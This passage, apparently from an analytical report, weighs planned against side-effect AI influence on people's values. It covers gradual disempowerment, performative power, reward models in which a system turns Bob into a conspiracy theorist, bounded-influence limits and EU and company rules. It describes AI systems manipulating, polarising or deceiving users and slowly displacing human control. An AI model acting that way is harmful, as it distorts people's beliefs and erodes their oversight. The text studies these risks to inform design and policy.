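The main argument against judging planned influence more serious is that side effects may do more harm in total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system seeks power.

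The argument starts from how economies, cultures and states come to serve human interests. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

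If AI replaces most human work, both kinds of control weaken. Strikes become less effective, households have less to spend, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended.

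They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich in absolute terms but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as total output grows.

Much of this concerns people's bargaining power rather than their values. A worker who loses her job to a machine loses influence, but her values and beliefs needn't change. Culture is the closest link to the cases in this report. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a process in which AI systems gradually take over producing, selecting and spreading beliefs and values, until culture no longer responds mainly to what people want and people can't recognise the change. The printing press and recommendation feeds changed which human works spread, but AI can also write the works and choose among them.

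Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual conversations could lead to this wider change. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those assistants distort their users' values but make them much more productive, teams that use them will win the work. Economically and culturally important decisions would then reflect values that people wouldn't have endorsed without AI, even though nobody profited from the distortion itself.

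The argument also relies on planned influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, and a company that shapes public opinion to protect its profits is planning its influence. They give no estimate of how likely any of this is, and the labour share they cite had not yet fallen.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, conflicts and changes in how people interpret the technology. People respond to what they believe AI will do, just as depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank because of a rumour. He expects that the anticipation of advanced AI will itself cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

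The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that people would use governments and public attitudes to protect their place in the economy, but the same companies would be putting pressure on both. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Resistance also depends on people noticing a change. Users recognised the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update, but users have much less to object to in a slight slant spread over years and many products.

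### Where the optimiser ends

The ranking also assumes that we can tell which influence is planned. Ammann replied to Carroll that whether influence counts as planned depends on where we draw the boundary around the optimiser. She argued that some of the pressure towards sameness comes from the economy around AI systems, and that an economy run and accelerated by AI might steer people systematically even if no single AI system did.

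The company described earlier, which chooses between next-click feeds by their long-run engagement, is a smaller example. Within each feed, the change in users' tastes is a side effect, but for the company as a whole it is planned if the winning version was chosen because it changed those tastes. In principle, the test is whether the company would have kept the same version if users' tastes had been fixed.

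Nobody can run that test on an economy, but the first argument for the ranking may apply fully to one. If customers whose tastes have narrowed are more profitable, and a regulator bans one technique for narrowing them, companies that find a substitute will grow by taking business from those that don't. So a safety team that looked inside a model and found no incentive to influence people would have examined only part of what shapes the model's behaviour.

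Ammann's original post drew on performative power, a measure that applies directly to companies. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 to describe a firm's ability to change how the people who use its algorithm behave. It is roughly the largest average change in users' behaviour that the firm could cause with the actions available to it.

The measure matters because a firm can make its predictions more accurate either by learning more about people or by changing what they do. Suppose a music service has to guess which genre each listener will play tomorrow, and listeners choose jazz on 60% of days. If it always guesses jazz, it is right 60% of the time. It might reach 70% by studying each listener's history. But if it puts jazz at the top of the home screen and listeners then choose it on 85% of days, the service can be right 85% of the time by always guessing jazz, without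 having learned anything more about them.

Ex-ante optimisation is using past data to predict behaviour that stays the same, and ex-post optimisation is choosing actions that make behaviour easier to predict. A firm with little performative power can gain only by predicting better, while a firm with a lot of it can also gain by steering behaviour. Because the second firm can also cause large side effects, performative power measures how much a firm could change people, not why it does. Carroll considered the measure more useful for policy on misuse and competition than for explaining why an AI system would learn to change people's values.

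In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen uses the same term for a scientific claim's power to change what it describes. That power depends on how many people the claim reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it matters to them. A prediction that a bank will fail changes nothing if it comes from an unknown person, but might cause the failure if it comes from a famous economic institute. He argues that such influence is normal and often useful, but dangerous when concentrated in claims that don't deserve the trust people give them.

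His subject is science, but the argument also applies to a chatbot that millions of people consult about the same topic. If the chatbot has a slant, the number of people who see no other account matters more than whether anyone planned the slant. Reducing this reliance on one source might even increase total influence, since people would hear from more sources that could persuade them.

### Influence that people ask for

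Planned influence is sometimes the purpose of a system, as with the mathematics exercises mentioned at the start. A therapy chatbot helps a patient only if it changes their habits of thought, and most people would probably welcome a model that argues against false conspiracy theories.

The four arguments also apply to a good tutor, which tries another explanation when one fails, improves with capability, and pays most attention to the students it can help most. These are advantages as long as the score it is trying to raise measures what the student came to learn. If the score comes from a test that students can pass by memorising answers, the same persistence will produce students who memorise. Planned influence increases both the benefit of a good objective and the harm of a bad one, so the case for judging it more serious than side-effect influence is most convincing where nobody can specify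 which changes would be good.

People's objections to AI influence are only partly about whether it is planned. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the most disliked feature was AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, which 18% of respondents opposed. Many objected to the attempt itself because they wanted to make their own decisions. Others wanted AI to be neutral and worried about bias from designers, companies or governments. A biased account would trouble this second group even if the bias was a side effect of the data.

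### Which version of a person should decide

Asking the people affected can't reliably separate good influence from bad, because their answers change along with their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a mathematical model of this problem. An ordinary model of step-by-step decisions has a state of the world, s, a set of actions, a, and one fixed reward function. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, for evaluating what the system does.

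In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original self gives each showing a reward of −100. Once he has seen one he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and gives each showing +100. Suppose the system shows him the theories three times. The total depends on who does the judging:

| Judge | 1st showing | 2nd showing | 3rd showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
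| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A system that maximises engagement as it occurs is close to the first row. It incurs the initial loss if its horizon is at least three steps. The same numbers could describe the case of a pupil who hates piano practice but would come to love it. Most people would then want the system to go ahead, so we can't distinguish indoctrination from education by the mathematics alone.

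Letting the original Bob decide also has problems, though it seems safer. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will ask to remain one.

Honouring someone's original wishes can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, and will keep encouraging him even when he gives every further step a reward of −10.

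Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, as she is at each step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's, as she is at the end | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's, as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or push her somewhere she dislikes |
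| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no change to how she develops | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, for the immediate step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
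| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Requires a contested moral choice, and can still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It requires that every version of the person judge a policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it rules out any that could be improved for one version without being made worse for another. This allows influence that all the person's possible selves welcome. It forbids showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his original self objects, but it also forbids the piano lessons if the selves' ratings are the same as in Bob's case.

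So each of the eight objectives either permits influence that the person might reasonably reject or is too cautious to be much use. This finding comes from simple examples with known preferences, and it doesn't prove that no better objective exists. The problem is harder with real preferences, which are harder to learn. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

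Their definition of an incentive also blurs the distinction between planned influence and side effects. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. By that standard, a next-click feed has an incentive to disillusion its users if clickbait always gets the most immediate clicks. Under the definitions used here, the disillusionment is a side effect, because it brings the feed no benefit and reduces later clicks. The wider definition may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the feed.

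### Limits that apply whatever the cause

If the cause matters less than the size of the change, designers could simply limit the change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes this as "bounded influence", and applies it whether the influence is intentional or a by-product. Designers first choose a baseline policy, π₀, for comparison. It might be minimal intervention for a news feed, or a human tutor for an educational system, since a student ought to change. They then measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the real system and under the baseline at each time t:

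Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The proposal limits the sum of these distances over the whole period to a budget, B, and each distance to a maximum, δ. If designers measured weekly, a feed that moved someone 2 points from the baseline and kept her there for 50 weeks would use 100 points of the budget.

The second limit is meant to control how fast people change, but as written it caps how far they are from the baseline at any moment. With a δ of 5 points, a system could move someone 5 points in a day without breaking the limit, but would break it by moving her 6 points over ten years. A limit on speed would have to compare each distance from the baseline with the one before.

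Averaging causes a more serious problem. The formula compares expected preferences, so opposite changes cancel out. If a feed were equally likely to push a user 20 points left or 20 points right, Δ would be zero. For a population, the formula would also give an average shift of 0.8 points for the chatbot that moves 2% of its users by 40 points. Designers could average the size of each person's change instead, but they would then need to estimate how each person would have developed without the system.

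*Constructive Alignment* combines this limit with four other requirements. One requires that a system not increase, on average, factual errors in the beliefs that people's preferences depend on. This would apply to the false claims in the persuasion trials whether or not those claims persuaded anyone. Another requires that people endorse the outcome when they look back on it. What happened to Alice would meet this requirement, and the limit on influence is there partly to catch such cases.

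The paper concedes that using no intervention as the baseline can protect bad situations, such as an addiction that would have continued anyway. It recommends stricter requirements for systems with more influence, and treats the choice of limits as a moral decision that can't be derived from its mathematics.

Limiting measured influence and removing the incentive to influence people, discussed earlier, would work better together than apart. Removing the incentive doesn't stop influence that happens as a side effect. A limit covers side effects, but a system that still gains from influencing people will be rewarded for any influence the measurement misses.

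### How rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. The draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 banned subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applied if the techniques had either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way likely to cause significant harm. The final Act kept the reference to "the objective, or the effect", and its ban has applied since February 2025.

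The word "effect" seems to extend the ban to some side effects. A company need not have aimed to distort behaviour, but its technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban probably wouldn't cover a feed that makes tastes more alike by optimising for the next click, both because of this requirement and because greater similarity is hard to describe as significant harm.

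The ban's reach therefore depends on what "purposefully" means for a machine. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend using the minimal notion of intent described earlier. They also cite a test by which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it.

If applied strictly, this test could miss planned influence that training selected for. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that learned to polarise users without recognising or predicting any change in their opinions. An agent that writes out a plan to deceive someone would meet the test much more easily.

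Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour. A system could change what someone wants now but affect what she does only years later, when the two would be hard to connect. The final text still refers to behaviour. They also warned against defining manipulation as necessarily concealed, because a guilt trip can work on someone who knows what is happening.

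AI companies' own rules differ on what makes influence serious. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, set a threshold for models whose manipulative abilities could cause severe harm if someone misused them to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. That threshold depends on a model's ability to manipulate people, not on whether its training gave it an incentive to do so.

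OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to usage policies and the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ruled out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reasoning, and treated reluctance to disclose an attempt at influence as a warning sign. Both documents also told models to avoid sycophancy, which can occur without an agenda or anything to disclose.
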